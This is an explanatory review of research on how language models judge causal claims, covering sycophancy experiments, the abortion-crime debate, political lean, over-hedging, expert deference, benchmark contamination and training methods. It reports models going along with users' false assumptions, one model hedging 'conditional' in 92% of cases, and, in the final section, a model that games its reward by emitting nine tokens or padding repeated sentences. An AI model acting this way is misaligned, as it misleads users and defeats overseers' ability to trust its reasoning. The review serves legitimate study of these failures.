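Models can also turn weak evidence into a causal story. In *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2024) told three models to act as journalists and write catchy headlines for 100 abstracts about meaningless correlations, such as one between UFO sightings in Utah and American patents. GPT-4o mini presented the correlation as a cause in 35% of its headlines and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 34%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this least often, at a rate similar to the 22% that an earlier study found in human-written press releases.

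In a second version, the user wrongly described the findings as causal. All three models then wrote more causal headlines, and GPT-4o mini's rate rose the most. Chatbots responded similarly when the teachers asked for help with "visual learners", often going along with a false assumption they could have corrected.

A causal headline doesn't prove that the model would judge the claim true. The researchers asked for catchy headlines, and some of the results were obviously jokes, including one about the "Balloon Boy" meme "blowing up" Fiji's wind power, which they counted as a causal claim. All three models are now several generations old, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

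### What agreement does to the user

A chatbot can make someone too confident without saying anything false. Suppose a manager is 50% sure that thank-you notes reduce sick leave and asks for examples of companies where they worked. The chatbot finds three real ones. If the manager treats them as a fair sample, and thinks each is twice as likely to turn up if the notes work as if they don't, the manager's confidence rises to 67%, then 80%, then 89%. But the chatbot looked only for successes. If it would have found three whether or not the notes work, the manager should still be at 50%.

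In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) show mathematically that this can mislead even a perfectly rational person who doesn't know how the chatbot chose its examples. They also tested it on 557 people, who tried to guess the rule behind sets of three numbers, starting with 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people can easily guess something narrower, such as even numbers that go up by two. Participants stated a guess and their confidence in it, then received another set from a chatbot and guessed again, for three rounds in all.

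| How the chatbot chose new sets | Participants who found the rule | Change in confidence, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1's default behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random from sets that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |

GPT-5.1's default behaviour had about the same effect as deliberately confirming people's guesses. Participants became slightly more confident, though almost none had found the rule. Random sets helped far more people find the rule and greatly reduced confidence, which was appropriate because about 70% of that group were still wrong.

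The experiment can't show whether sycophancy caused GPT-5.1's responses. The model may instead have treated each guess as a request for examples that fit. A number puzzle also involves little emotion or prior belief, so the effect could be larger or smaller when people ask about their health or politics.

Batista and Griffiths also cite a 2025 study by Steve Rathje and colleagues, in which brief conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people more extreme in their views and more certain of them. Participants rated the agreeable replies higher in quality and were more willing to use such a chatbot again. Developers who train models on ratings like these may be rewarding the behaviour that misleads users.

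## How well do models handle questions on which the evidence is divided?

A model is at fault when it gives in to a mistaken user, but on some causal questions nobody yet knows who is mistaken. Researchers have argued for 25 years about whether legalised abortion lowered crime in the United States. A model can fail on this question by confidently repeating the claim that it did, or by saying only that experts disagree.

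### Calibration without an answer key

To check a model's calibration, researchers need to know which claims proved correct. When the evidence is divided, they don't know this, so they have to use a substitute for the correct answers.

The closest substitute for a known answer is later evidence. Researchers can record the probability a model gives a claim now and score it once better studies appear. This can take decades, and the newer studies may repeat the faults of the older ones, as studies of moderate drinking did for years.

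Researchers can also compare the model's answers with a survey of experts. But the share of experts who agree with a claim is not the probability that it is true. If 100 economists each think a claim is 60% likely, all 100 may say they agree with it, and a model that assigns it a 60% probability will look far too cautious. The result also depends on who counts as an expert.

A third standard is the spread of estimates across studies. It would expose a model that assigns far too much probability to one estimate. However, the spread doesn't reflect errors that the studies share, such as those from flaws in crime records they all use.

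### Did legalised abortion lower crime?

Five US states allowed abortion in 1970, and the Supreme Court legalised it nationwide in 1973. Crime began a long fall in the early 1990s. Donohue and Levitt (2001) argued in *The Impact of Legalized Abortion on Crime* that legalisation contributed to this fall, and Levitt's 2005 bestseller *Freakonomics*, written with Stephen Dubner, made the idea famous.

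Legal abortion is supposed to reduce crime through two effects. The cohort-size effect is that fewer births lead to fewer young people, who commit more crime than their elders. The selection effect is that the births prevented are mainly unwanted, and unwanted children are more likely to have hard lives and turn to crime. The selection effect is the surprising part because it implies that the people who were born were less prone to crime.

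Crime began to fall about 18 years after the legalisation of abortion, and it fell sooner in the five states that legalised it early. States with high abortion rates in the 1970s and 1980s saw larger falls in crime in the 1990s. Donohue and Levitt concluded that abortion might account for as much as half of the national decline.

New York and Utah differ in many ways besides abortion, so the paper ended with a stricter test that compared people of different ages in the same state and year. Fifteen- and sixteen-year-olds in Illinois in 1995, for example, had the same police and economy. If the abortion rate was higher when the younger group was conceived, the theory predicts fewer arrests in that group, after allowing for the usual difference between the two ages.

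Foote and Goetz (2007), in a comment also titled *The Impact of Legalized Abortion on Crime*, showed that a coding error had spoiled this test. The program left out the controls for each state in each year, which confine the comparison to a single state. Adding them cut the estimated effects on property crime and violent crime by more than half.

Foote and Goetz also objected that the test counted total arrests instead of arrests per person. Suppose a state has 30,000 abortions and 100,000 births in one year, and 30,000 abortions and 120,000 births in the next. If 1% of the people born in each year are later arrested, the first group has 1,000 arrests and the second 1,200. The group with the higher ratio of abortions to births has fewer arrests, although its members are just as likely to be arrested. When Foote and Goetz used arrests per person, the effects fell to almost zero.

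Donohue and Levitt replied in 2006 that poor data had hidden the effect. The abortion figures were based on where the operation took place, not where the woman lived, and many of the children had since moved to another state. With better figures there was still no effect on property crime, but the effect on violent crime returned. Its statistical significance depends on how much the calculation allows for correlated errors within a state. Foote and Goetz's more cautious method gives a t-statistic of 1.5, below the usual threshold of about 2, while the original method implies about 2.6. Joyce made a similar allowance in *Further Tests of Abortion and Crime* (2006) and found effects that were insignificant or in the wrong direction.

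The comparisons between states have a different weakness. States with high abortion rates already had much more crime between 1970 and 1984, before legalisation could have affected it. Some other factor, such as dense cities, might have raised both abortion rates and crime. If that factor's effect on crime later weakened, crime would have fallen most in those states even if abortion had no effect. Foote and Goetz let states with high earlier crime follow their own trend and compared only states in the same part of the country. With both adjustments, the abortion effect was no longer significant, though it remained significant with either adjustment alone.

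The best argument for the theory is Donohue and Levitt's 2001 forecast that abortion would lower crime by a further 1% a year for two decades. They later repeated their analyses on data from 1997 to 2014 and, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported, credited abortion with 45% of the fall in crime since the early 1990s. *Abortion crime controversy update* (Gelman, 2024) quotes their more recent defence that all seven original analyses gave results at least as strong on the new data. Over the whole period, violent crime fell by 62% in high-abortion states and rose by 3% in low-abortion states.

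Flexible analysis can't easily explain this success, because Donohue and Levitt had fixed their methods years before. Confounding could explain part of it, because if something else was bringing crime down in states like New York, it may have continued. The comparison of ages within a state is harder to dismiss, since a rival cause would have to affect particular ages in particular states and years in step with past abortion rates.

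Donohue and Levitt also argue that nobody has another viable explanation for the fall in crime. Gelman, a statistician, doubts that the fall needs a single explanation. He also quotes the criminologists Graham Farrell and Nick Tilley, who credit better locks and car immobilisers and point out that crime fell in all high-income countries. Britain, one of their examples, legalised abortion in the late 1960s, which weakens that point. But *Abortion and Crime* (Joyce, 2009) found little support for the theory in British data either.

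Abortion laws could affect crime by changing how many people are born or how likely each person is to commit crime, and evidence from Romania helps separate the two. The country banned abortion in 1966 and legalised it again in 1989. Hjalmarsson, Mitrut and Pop-Eleches (2021), in *The Impact of Abortion on Crime and Crime-Related Behavior*, found that both reforms changed the amount of crime but had no significant effect on crime per person. In Romania, at least, the effect seems to have come from the number of births.

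According to Joyce's review, criminologists largely dismiss the theory, while economists are divided over it. So a standard based on expert surveys would give different answers depending on which field was surveyed.

The spread of estimates is no safer as a guide. Besides the figures of 50% and 45%, there is a third from a 2004 review by Levitt, summarised by Australia's Productivity Commission. Levitt attributed 10 points of a 34-point fall in violent crime to abortion, or about 29%, and rated the certainty of that estimate as medium. All three figures come from the same researchers and largely the same kind of comparison. A model that put abortion's share between 25% and 50% would match them all but exclude the critics' view that the true share may be close to zero.

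### Three answers to the same reader

Suppose that someone has just read the claim in a bestseller and asks a chatbot whether it is true. A credulous answer might be:

> Yes. Legal abortion meant fewer unwanted children, who are the most likely to turn to crime. Crime started to fall eighteen years later, as expected, and abortion explains about half of the drop.

An evasive one might be:

> Some researchers have found a link, while others dispute it. Many factors influence crime, and correlation does not prove causation, so a range of sources is worth consulting.

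Everything in the evasive answer is true, but it would be just as true of nearly any other claim in the book, so the reader learns nothing about this one.

A good answer might be:

> Legalising abortion may have reduced crime, but the evidence is much less settled than a bestseller might suggest. Fewer births mean fewer young people, so legalisation probably prevented some crime that way. I'd give about a 40% chance to the bolder claim that the people who were born were less likely to commit crimes, and only about 10% to the claim that abortion explains nearly half of the fall in crime. The best evidence in favour is that, as predicted, crime kept falling faster in high-abortion states for two decades after the original paper. But those states had unusually high crime to begin with, so something else may have brought it down. The strictest test in the original paper had a coding error, and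 the result weakened a lot once the error was corrected. And when Romania banned and later legalised abortion, crime per person didn't clearly change. I'd raise my estimate if independent researchers found the effect in arrests per person, comparing people born a year or two apart in the same place.

The percentages are a judgement, and another careful reader of the same studies might put the selection effect at 25% or 55%. The answer is specific enough for the user to disagree with, and it separates two claims that the book conflates, one likely and one unlikely.

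### When ideologies expect different results

Abortion is a political subject, and a political lean picked up in training could affect which causal claims a model accepts. In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) used EconCausal, the collection of 10,490 published economic findings, to test models for such a lean. They asked four language models, without showing them the results, what a supporter of government intervention and a supporter of free markets would each expect. The two expectations differed for 1,056 findings, such as the effect of a higher minimum wage on employment.

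Twenty models then predicted the published results.

| | Other findings | All contested findings | Result favoured the intervention view | Result favoured the market view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 commercial models | 74.5% | 60.8% | 72.5% | 64.1% |
| 7 open models | 63.8% | 51.7% | 66.1% | 51.9% |

*Average accuracy. The last two columns cover the 878 contested findings that matched one of the two views.*

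The models did worse on contested findings, but much of the gap comes from the 178 findings that matched neither view. Judging from the averages, commercial models got about 21% of these right, compared with 69% of the other 878. Many of the 178 were probably null or mixed results, and models are bad at predicting null results whether or not the question is political.

Seventeen of the 20 models were more accurate when the result favoured intervention. The average gap in accuracy was 10.5 percentage points. The gap was largest in health care, at 20 points, and was 1 point in trade.

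Lee and colleagues tested whether results that favour markets are simply harder to predict. They had GPT-5 mini rate the difficulty of each finding from 1 to 5, then matched 352 findings that favoured markets with 352 that favoured intervention, by topic and difficulty. The gap shrank only to 9.5 points, and the same 17 models still showed it. In a separate analysis that also adjusted for whether the effect was positive or negative, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.5 times as high when the result favoured intervention. Both checks depend on GPT-5 mini's ratings, and if it has the same lean towards intervention, it might misjudge which findings are hard.

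The exceptions were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which did slightly better when the result favoured markets. The largest gap was 3.3 points, for Opus, which could easily be chance with this many findings, so these three models showed no clear lean in either direction. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had the usual gap, at 12.8 points. All of these models are older than the current generation, and the newer ones in the study tended to have smaller gaps.

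A gap in accuracy can also appear without any political preference. Of the 878 findings, 58% favoured intervention. Suppose a model reliably answers half of the questions correctly and guesses on the rest, choosing the intervention side 58% of the time to match that share. It would score 79% when the result favoured intervention and 71% when it favoured markets, a gap of 8 points. The real models picked the intervention side in 59.5% of the predictions that matched one of the two views, so their overall lean was small. Matching by difficulty doesn't remove this problem, because it leaves the models' guesses unchanged.

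The labels raise doubts too. The four models that labeled findings as contested came from the GPT, Claude, Qwen and Grok families, which were also tested. Two economics professors accepted 94% and 98% of a sample of the labels, but they saw each label before judging it, which makes agreement more likely. "Contested" also means only that two ideologies predict different results. The evidence on a given question may be clear, and the answer key contains one published result for each question. The study therefore provides some evidence about models' political lean, but little about whether they express the right amount of doubt when studies conflict.

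### When "it depends" is a refusal to judge

A model can hedge too much as well as believe too readily. CausalT3, a set of short causal scenarios, includes 100 cases about what would have happened if something had been different. The model can answer "valid", "invalid" or, if essential information is missing, "conditional". Chang reports that GPT-5.2 answered "conditional" 92% of the time, which he calls paralysis, and rejected only 20% of the invalid claims, compared with 75% for the older GPT-4 Turbo.

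A user learns very little from an answer that comes up nine times in ten, but it isn't clear how many of GPT-5.2's answers of this kind were wrong. In one case Chang uses to illustrate the fault, Bob presses a button and a machine beeps, and the claim is that it would not have beeped if he hadn't pressed the button. GPT-5.2 replied that this depends on whether anything else could trigger the beep. Yet in another case, where Alice presses a button and a light turns on, the answer key lists "conditional" as correct for much the same reason.

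Chang's other figures suggest that many of the answers were right. In his breakdown of errors, GPT-5.2 was correct in 59.5% of cases and hedged too much in only 15%. It gave a firm answer in 8% of cases, so if the figures describe the same answers, "conditional" must have been correct in at least half of all cases.

Chang's definition of a wise refusal is more useful than the 92% figure. Under it, a model should recognise that the evidence can't settle the claim, identify the missing information, and say what would follow from each way it could turn out. GPT-5.2 does at least the first two in its reply about Bob. The evasive answer about abortion includes no facts that would help decide the question.

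Refusing to answer, even for good reasons, can be unhelpful when a model could give a probability instead. For example, Bob's button probably caused the beep. A model can put the probability at 90% and add that finding a second trigger would change its answer.

### What developers ask for

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to match its uncertainty to the evidence and reasoning, even when this conflicts with official scientific or government bodies. Anthropic also wants balance on political questions, but treats deliberately vague answers that avoid controversy as a failure of honesty.

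In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks models to describe the significant views on a disputed topic fairly and to give weight to those with better support. It also ranks answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. This ranking discourages needless hedging, but nobody can apply it to a question such as whether legalizing abortion reduced crime without knowing which answer is right.

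Anthropic and OpenAI both published tests of political bias in late 2025. Anthropic compared Claude's replies to matching requests from opposite political sides, and OpenAI graded replies to questions with varying political slants. These tests show whether a model treats the two sides alike, which is only part of the guidance. A model that gave equally vague answers to both sides could look even-handed while expressing too much doubt about one claim and too little about another.

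### Should a model defer to experts?

The case for deferring to experts is that they are usually better informed. Suppose that experts are right on 90% of yes-or-no questions in some field, that a model answering on its own is right on 80%, and that their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 26 questions in 100, and the experts will be right on 18 of those. A model that overruled the experts each time would therefore be wrong more often than one that deferred. It would also give the same wrong answer to everyone who asked, whereas one contrarian economist misleads fewer people.

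The model's own judgement is still useful in this example. When it disagrees with the experts, the chance that they are right falls from 90% to 69%, and when it agrees, the chance rises to 97%. So the model should usually give the experts' answer but adjust its confidence. In practice the adjustment should be smaller, because models learn from what experts write and so share many of their errors.

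Deference works less well where experts are less reliable. If experts were right only 60% of the time, the model would be right in 73% of disagreements. Always deferring also means rejecting every sound contrarian claim, including the claim that the hot hand is real, which experts dismissed as an illusion for thirty years.

Deferring to experts on abortion and crime doesn't give a single answer, since a model would first have to choose between criminologists and economists. A poll of experts also wouldn't have revealed the coding error, which someone else found by checking the data and programs that Donohue and Levitt shared. Models can now do this kind of checking themselves. A model that has rerun the analysis has better grounds to depart from expert opinion than one that relies only on the story's plausibility, and it can report both the expert opinion and its own findings to the user.

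## How should the skill be measured?

Before trusting a model that disagrees with experts, a reader would want to know how often it is right about similar claims. No existing test can measure this. A better test could combine unpublished results like those in the replicability challenge, paired cases like those in CausalT5k, and users with strong opinions like those in the framing experiments.

### Four kinds of claim and three kinds of user

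Suppose a chain of 80 gyms tests two ideas for getting members to come more often. Most people would expect opening an hour earlier to work, but would be surprised if removing the lockers did. A test writer can invent two studies of each idea. In one, the chain picks 40 gyms at random to make the change. In the other, managers volunteer their gyms, and those who volunteer may be keen managers whose attendance would have risen anyway. All four studies report the same rise in attendance.

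| | Gyms chosen by lot | Managers volunteered |
|---|---|---|
| **Removing the lockers (surprising)** | Accept | Reject |
| **Opening earlier (expected)** | Accept | Reject |

A model that judges claims by plausibility will accept both early-opening studies and reject both locker studies, getting two of the four right. Rejecting everything also gets two right. Only a model that accounts for how the chain chose the gyms gets all four. If the test contained only surprising claims that were unsound and expected claims that were sound, judging by plausibility would earn a perfect score.

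The sound studies have to be strong. In the earlier example of surprising claims with a 10% prior, an ordinary significant result left a 64% chance that the claim was true, and a cautious model could reasonably reject it. A result significant at the 0.1% level would have raised the chance to 99%. The expected claims should also have little other evidence for them, or a model could rightly believe them despite a poor study.

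Nobody can recall the result of an invented study, and its writer knows the right answer, but planted flaws may be too easy to find. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested how well models detect errors in policy research. The first reasoning models caught around 30% of the errors, and in July 2026 Codex 5.6 Sol caught 99% in a set of single-error cases. A model that flagged everything would catch 100%, so the study also measures how many flags are valid, though for a model earlier than Codex 5.6 Sol.

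The test therefore also needs real claims, to show whether skill with invented studies carries over to them. The replication results for these claims should come out after the model's training data ends. Before the results come out, researchers should ask laypeople and experts what they expect. Comparing the two groups' answers helps separate counterintuitive claims from contrarian ones, and collecting them early avoids hindsight bias, which makes known results seem less surprising.

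Each claim then goes to the model in three separate conversations. One user asks about it neutrally, one is certain that it is true, and one is certain that it is false. None of them should claim expertise, so that their certainty gives the model no evidence about the claim. If the model gives a claim a 65% chance of being true with the believer and 20% with the doubter, the 45-point gap comes from social influence alone. The test needs the doubter as well as the believer because some models become more sceptical whenever a user pushes them, and would look resistant to pressure if tested only with a believer.

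### Why accuracy misleads

Suppose 80 of the 100 claims in a test are unsound. The table compares three judges, counting a claim as accepted if the judge gives it more than a 50% chance of being sound.

| Judge | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 0% | 80% | 0% | 100% | 0.20 |
| Always says 20% | 80% | 0% | 100% | 0.16 |
| Right on 75% of both kinds, says 75% or 25% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.19 |

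The only judge with any skill has the lowest accuracy. Sensitivity exposes the other two, which never accept a sound claim.

The Brier score can mislead too, since the skilled judge scores worse than one that always says 20%. The skilled judge accepts 15 of the 20 sound claims and 20 of the 80 unsound ones, so only 43% of the claims it accepts are sound, yet it gives each of them a 75% chance of being sound. If it had said 43% for those claims and 8% for the rest, it would have scored 0.13. To avoid penalising a model for not knowing the proportion of sound claims, the test should either contain equal numbers of sound and unsound claims or give the model that proportion. With equal numbers, the skilled judge still scores 0.19, while a constant answer scores 0.25 at best.

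Probabilities need a separate score, because a model can rank cases well and still give poor probabilities. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) had four models forecast whether 675 late-stage cancer trials would run to completion. About three-quarters did. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranked the trials fairly well, with an AUC of 0.77, but it answered exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of them. Its Brier score was 0.223, worse than the 0.185 it would have earned by forecasting the overall completion rate for every trial. Rescaling its forecasts to make them less extreme improved the score to 0.148.

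### What counts as the right answer

For invented studies, the writer sets the correct answer, but for real claims, researchers have to choose a label. The simplest label is the outcome of one replication. That works when the outcome is clear, but for a disputed claim, the outcome can depend on how researchers define a successful replication.

If a study found a correlation of 0.25 and a replication with 545 people found 0.10, the median figures from SCORE, the replication would be statistically significant in the same direction and so succeed by the usual standard. But its 95% confidence interval, about 0.02 to 0.18, would exclude the original 0.25, so it would fail by another standard. That standard gave the lowest success rate of the thirteen in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*. The highest came from pooling each replication with its original study,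 which favours success because the original was already positive.

*Evaluation of replication success* (van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás, 2026) examines how reliable such standards are at SCORE's typical sample sizes. It concludes that one original study and one replication often provide too little information for a firm verdict. SCORE's teams replicated 94.5% of its claims only once.

Pooling several replications reduces the role of luck. Four pooled replications with 545 people each would detect a true correlation of 0.10 more than 99% of the time, compared with about 65% for one. Many disputed effects would then turn out to be real but small. When van Aert and colleagues combined each original study with its replication, they could rule out "no effect" for 59% to 81% of the pairs, depending on the method. The dispute would shift to whether such a small effect supports the author's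 claim. Running several replications is also expensive.

Expert panels can judge whether a study's design supports a causal conclusion, which replication can't do. But a panel that votes on the claims would mark nearly all contrarian ones unsound, and its verdict on a disputed claim, such as the claim that legalizing abortion reduced crime, would depend on who was on the panel. Researchers can reduce this problem by showing the panel the study's design but not its result.

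Test designers could also drop disputed claims. *Guess the Replication*, an online game from the Münster Center for Open Science, leaves out the roughly one-third of replications in its database that had mixed results, for simplicity. In a test of models, the same choice would remove the claims on which users most need careful advice and would hide overconfidence.

The label can instead be a probability. If the evidence gives a claim a 40% chance, the model's penalty is the squared difference between its answer and 40%. An answer of 40% gets no penalty, 5% gets 0.12 and 95% gets 0.30. If the label were a single failed replication, coded 0, an answer of 40% would get a penalty of 0.16 and the overconfident 5% would get almost none. Chance differences in outcomes would average out over many such claims, but a test may contain only a few dozen.

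Probability labels are weak because they rest on estimates that nobody can check. A reasonable compromise would be to use pooled replications to decide whether the effect exists and a blinded panel to decide whether the design shows a cause. Claims that remain disputed would get a probability label and be scored separately, so that doubtful labels can't affect the main results.

### Keeping the results out of the model's memory

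A model trained on a replication report can repeat the reported result without judging the claim. Developers can't detect this contamination by searching the training data for the test's wording, as they often do, because a newly written question about an old result has no wording in common with the report. Rephrasing existing questions doesn't protect the test either. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) cites an experiment in which a fairly small model, trained on rephrased test questions, matched GPT-4's scores.

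Another check compares a model's performance on events before and after its training cutoff, when its training data ends. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models about 254 events from the prediction market Manifold. On the 208 questions in the main set, the pooled forecast of ten large commercial models had a Brier score of 0.254 (lower is better), and that of five small open models was 36% worse. On 94 questions that resolved after every model's cutoff, the gap shrank to 9% because the large models' score worsened to 0.312, while the small models' score barely changed. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth, although rankings based on 94 questions are partly noise.

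A before-and-after comparison can't prove that memory caused the large models' decline, though memory is the obvious explanation. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, ran such a comparison on five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. None of the models could have seen the answers, yet four of the five did significantly better on the older questions, a pattern that usually counts as a sign of contamination. Models know more about the period near their cutoff, so their forecasts are worse for events further past it.

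Two designs from economics can help detect memory. One is a regression discontinuity. A model's knowledge should fade gradually, so a sudden drop in performance exactly at its cutoff suggests memory. The other is difference-in-differences, which adds a comparison with a second model that saw none of the answers and whose knowledge fades in a similar way. In one such comparison, Zhang and Stadie found a significant drop for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff, but none for the other current models at their own cutoffs. These methods don't suit replication results well, because the results arrive in batches. All of SCORE's came out together, so any before-and-after comparison would compare different projects.

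Contamination inflates a model's score most on surprising claims. Suppose traces of an outcome in the training data move the model's forecast halfway to the truth. If the outcome was expected and the forecast would have been 80%, it rises to 90%, and the squared error falls by 0.03, from 0.04 to 0.01. If the outcome was a surprise and the forecast would have been 20%, it rises to 60%, and the squared error falls by 0.48, from 0.64 to 0.16.

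Zhang and Stadie tested how knowing outcomes affects a model's forecasting scores. They trained two copies of a model on the same news-style documents, but included the outcomes for only one copy. With 64 documents per question, knowing the outcomes improved the Brier score by 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and by 0.128 on the hardest fifth. A model that saw the outcomes in training could therefore look especially good at recognising sound contrarian claims.

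The cancer-trial study shows how a common precaution, looking separately at trials whose results were posted recently, can fail to rule out recall. All 675 trials had reached their main endpoint before Claude Opus 5.5's cutoff, regardless of when their results were posted. From the design alone, without a title, Claude gave the exact eight-digit registry number for 69% of all the trials and 66% of those with the newest results. The other models did so for 43% to 63%. Asking the models whether they recognised a trial was useless, because they answered yes for 89% to 99% of the trials.

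On 136 other trials that the registry first listed as finished or stopped after GPT-5.5's cutoff, the four models' AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.72. With the same information, their AUCs on the original set had ranged from 0.72 to 0.90. The models may have scored lower because they remembered fewer outcomes, or because the newer trials are harder to forecast. Fezzi found that Claude's lead over GPT-5.5 was only 0.01 on trials whose outcomes Claude alone could have seen, and 0.24 on trials whose outcomes neither model could have seen. If memory explained Claude's lead, it should have been larger on the first group. But the second group contained only 43 trials, nine of which had stopped.

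The input can also reveal the answer. When a cancer trial ends, the registry replaces the planned number of patients with the actual number, which is low if the trial stopped early. The ratio of actual to planned patients alone sorted the trials with an AUC of 0.76. In a test of replication, a journal page with a later correction or critical comment could also reveal the result, so the model should see each paper as it stood before the replication.

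A model's real cutoff also often differs from the published one, as *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) notes. In addition, a replication team may present its results at a conference months before publishing them. The safest method is to record the model's answers before the results exist, which *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes as the ideal. The test should cover the claims from every study in a planned replication project, because researchers who choose claims afterwards may pick the ones that made news.

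Web search needs the same care. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* found that searches limited to earlier dates still leak later information. One search returned an article on how America's Electoral College works, which was relevant to the query only because of the events of 6 January 2021. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), filtering out later information made little difference to one system's predictions about legal cases but removed nearly all of its apparent skill at ranking shares.

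### How many claims are enough?

The standard error of a percentage depends on the true rate, p, and the number of claims, n:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The last round of the replicability challenge had 41 claims. With that many, the standard error of a 50% rate is about 8 points, so a model that scores 50% could easily have a true rate of 35% or 65%. With 400 claims, the standard error falls to 2.5 points and the range narrows to between 45% and 55%.

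Dividing the claims into four kinds makes the estimates much less precise. With 100 claims of each kind, the standard error is 5 points for each rate and 7 points for the difference between two of them. If a model accepted 60% of expected sound claims but only 50% of surprising ones, a test of this size would usually miss the difference. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 400 claims of each kind, or 1,600 in all. Using three versions of each claim triples the number of answers without adding claims, though it does make comparisons between users more precise, because each claim is compared with itself.

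Replication projects can't supply 1,600 claims any time soon. SCORE tested 274, and the whole programme involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science. Requiring results from after the models' training cutoff shrinks the supply further. On the 43 cancer trials that no model could have seen, the 95% interval for GPT-5.5's AUC ran from 0.35 to 0.79, so the model could have been anywhere from worse than guessing to quite good. Most of the 1,600 claims would therefore have to come from invented studies. A few hundred real claims could then show whether sensitivity and specificity are similar on real studies.

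### The Center for Open Science's benchmarks

The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* is a project to test models on replicating studies, reviewing them, and designing new ones. It has published results only for replication.

*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) used 39 claims from SCORE, 20 of which had replicated. An AI agent had to extract the details of the original study, search the web for new data, plan and run the analysis, and decide whether the claim had replicated. The researchers supplied the right data for the analysis so that a failed search wouldn't affect the later steps.

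GPT-5 reached the same conclusion as the human replicators for 30 of the 39 claims, o3 for 26, GPT-4o for 24 and GPT-5 mini for 19. Answering "replicated" every time would have matched them on 20. With so few claims, GPT-5's true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 62% to 87%. The agents were weakest at finding data. Of the 19 studies with suitable data online, GPT-5 found at least one of the human team's sources for 63% and all of them for only 16%.

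These scores measure how well a model can carry out a replication when it has the data and the replicators' code, not whether it could have judged the claim beforehand. All four models are at least a generation old, but newer ones may soon have scores, because a Princeton leaderboard for AI agents now includes the benchmark.

In June 2026 the Center for Open Science was developing a second benchmark, on whether models make consistent and justified choices when several analyses are defensible. The reviewing role, which comes after that, includes assessing claims and estimating whether they will replicate, so it is the closest to judging whether a surprising claim is sound. When the Center launched the project, it planned to have models evaluate every paper and expert teams evaluate some of them, without telling the experts which studies other researchers were retesting. The expert evaluations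 would provide a human score on the same papers. The Center could also measure sycophancy at little extra cost by putting each claim to the models three times, with a neutral user, a believer and a doubter.

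## Can the skill be trained?

Developers can also use a test to train a model by rewarding verdicts that score well. Researchers have improved models' forecasts this way in biology and AI research, and others have made models less deferential to users. Almost none of the evidence comes from social science.

### Why ordinary training can work against it

A chatbot starts as a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Developers then train it on examples of good answers and often on people's choices between pairs of answers. Suppose a user is sure that the supermarket's thank-you notes kept staff healthy, and a rater compares two replies. In one, the chatbot agrees and explains how stress weakens the immune system. In the other, it asks how the chain chose its 20 shops. A rater who has only a minute and won't check the causal claim may well prefer the first, and training on that choice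 makes similar replies more likely. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024) describes how human feedback can encourage answers that match users' beliefs over truthful ones.

Part of the problem arises before preference training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of small open models, from base models to finished chatbots. Every base model already deferred to claims in the question, and gave a professor's claim more weight than an unreliable person's. But base models largely kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason, while every later version gave in more often. Penalizing sycophancy during preference training might therefore stop a model from giving in to objections but leave it deferring to claims in the question.

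Earlier studies reached different conclusions about when sycophancy arises, partly because they counted how often models changed their answers, which also depends on a model's initial confidence. If a user's remark cuts the odds on the right answer by a factor of five, a model that started at 9 to 1 keeps its answer and one that started at 3 to 1 changes it, even though the remark influenced both equally.

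Rewarding only correct answers causes a different problem. Suppose a claim has a 60% chance of being sound, and a model gets 1 point for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. It averages 0.60 points if it always answers "sound", but only 0.52 (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) if it answers "sound" 60% of the time. Training therefore pushes it towards certainty, and *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) found that this kind of training makes calibration worse.

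### Learning from results

Training on outcomes avoids the need for raters. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, collected 11,488 pairs of AI research ideas from public leaderboards. A model read a research goal and descriptions of two methods, with all results removed, and had to predict which method had scored better. It got credit only if it chose the right method in both orders of presentation.

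| Version of Qwen3 8B, a small open model | Accuracy | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 0.251 | 0.09 |
| Trained directly on the outcomes | 77% | 0.168 | 0.14 |
| Rewarded for correct predictions after reasoning | 73% | 0.176 | 0.16 |
| Shown examples of reasoning, then rewarded | 71% | 0.194 | 0.17 |

GPT-5, which had no such training, scored 61%. Every trained version of Qwen3 improved its Brier score, to between 0.168 and 0.219. Their calibration got worse, but they became so much better at sorting the ideas that their Brier scores still improved overall. When the researchers trained with rewards, they gave 3 points for a correct prediction and took away 3 for a wrong one, so the models had no incentive to give accurate probabilities.

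The rewards didn't encourage honest reasoning either. Late in training, the model that learned from rewards alone stopped reasoning and produced only nine tokens (words or parts of words), enough to collect the points for format and for the verdict. When the researchers penalised short responses, it repeated three or four sentences before answering. Showing the model examples of reasoning first prevented this.

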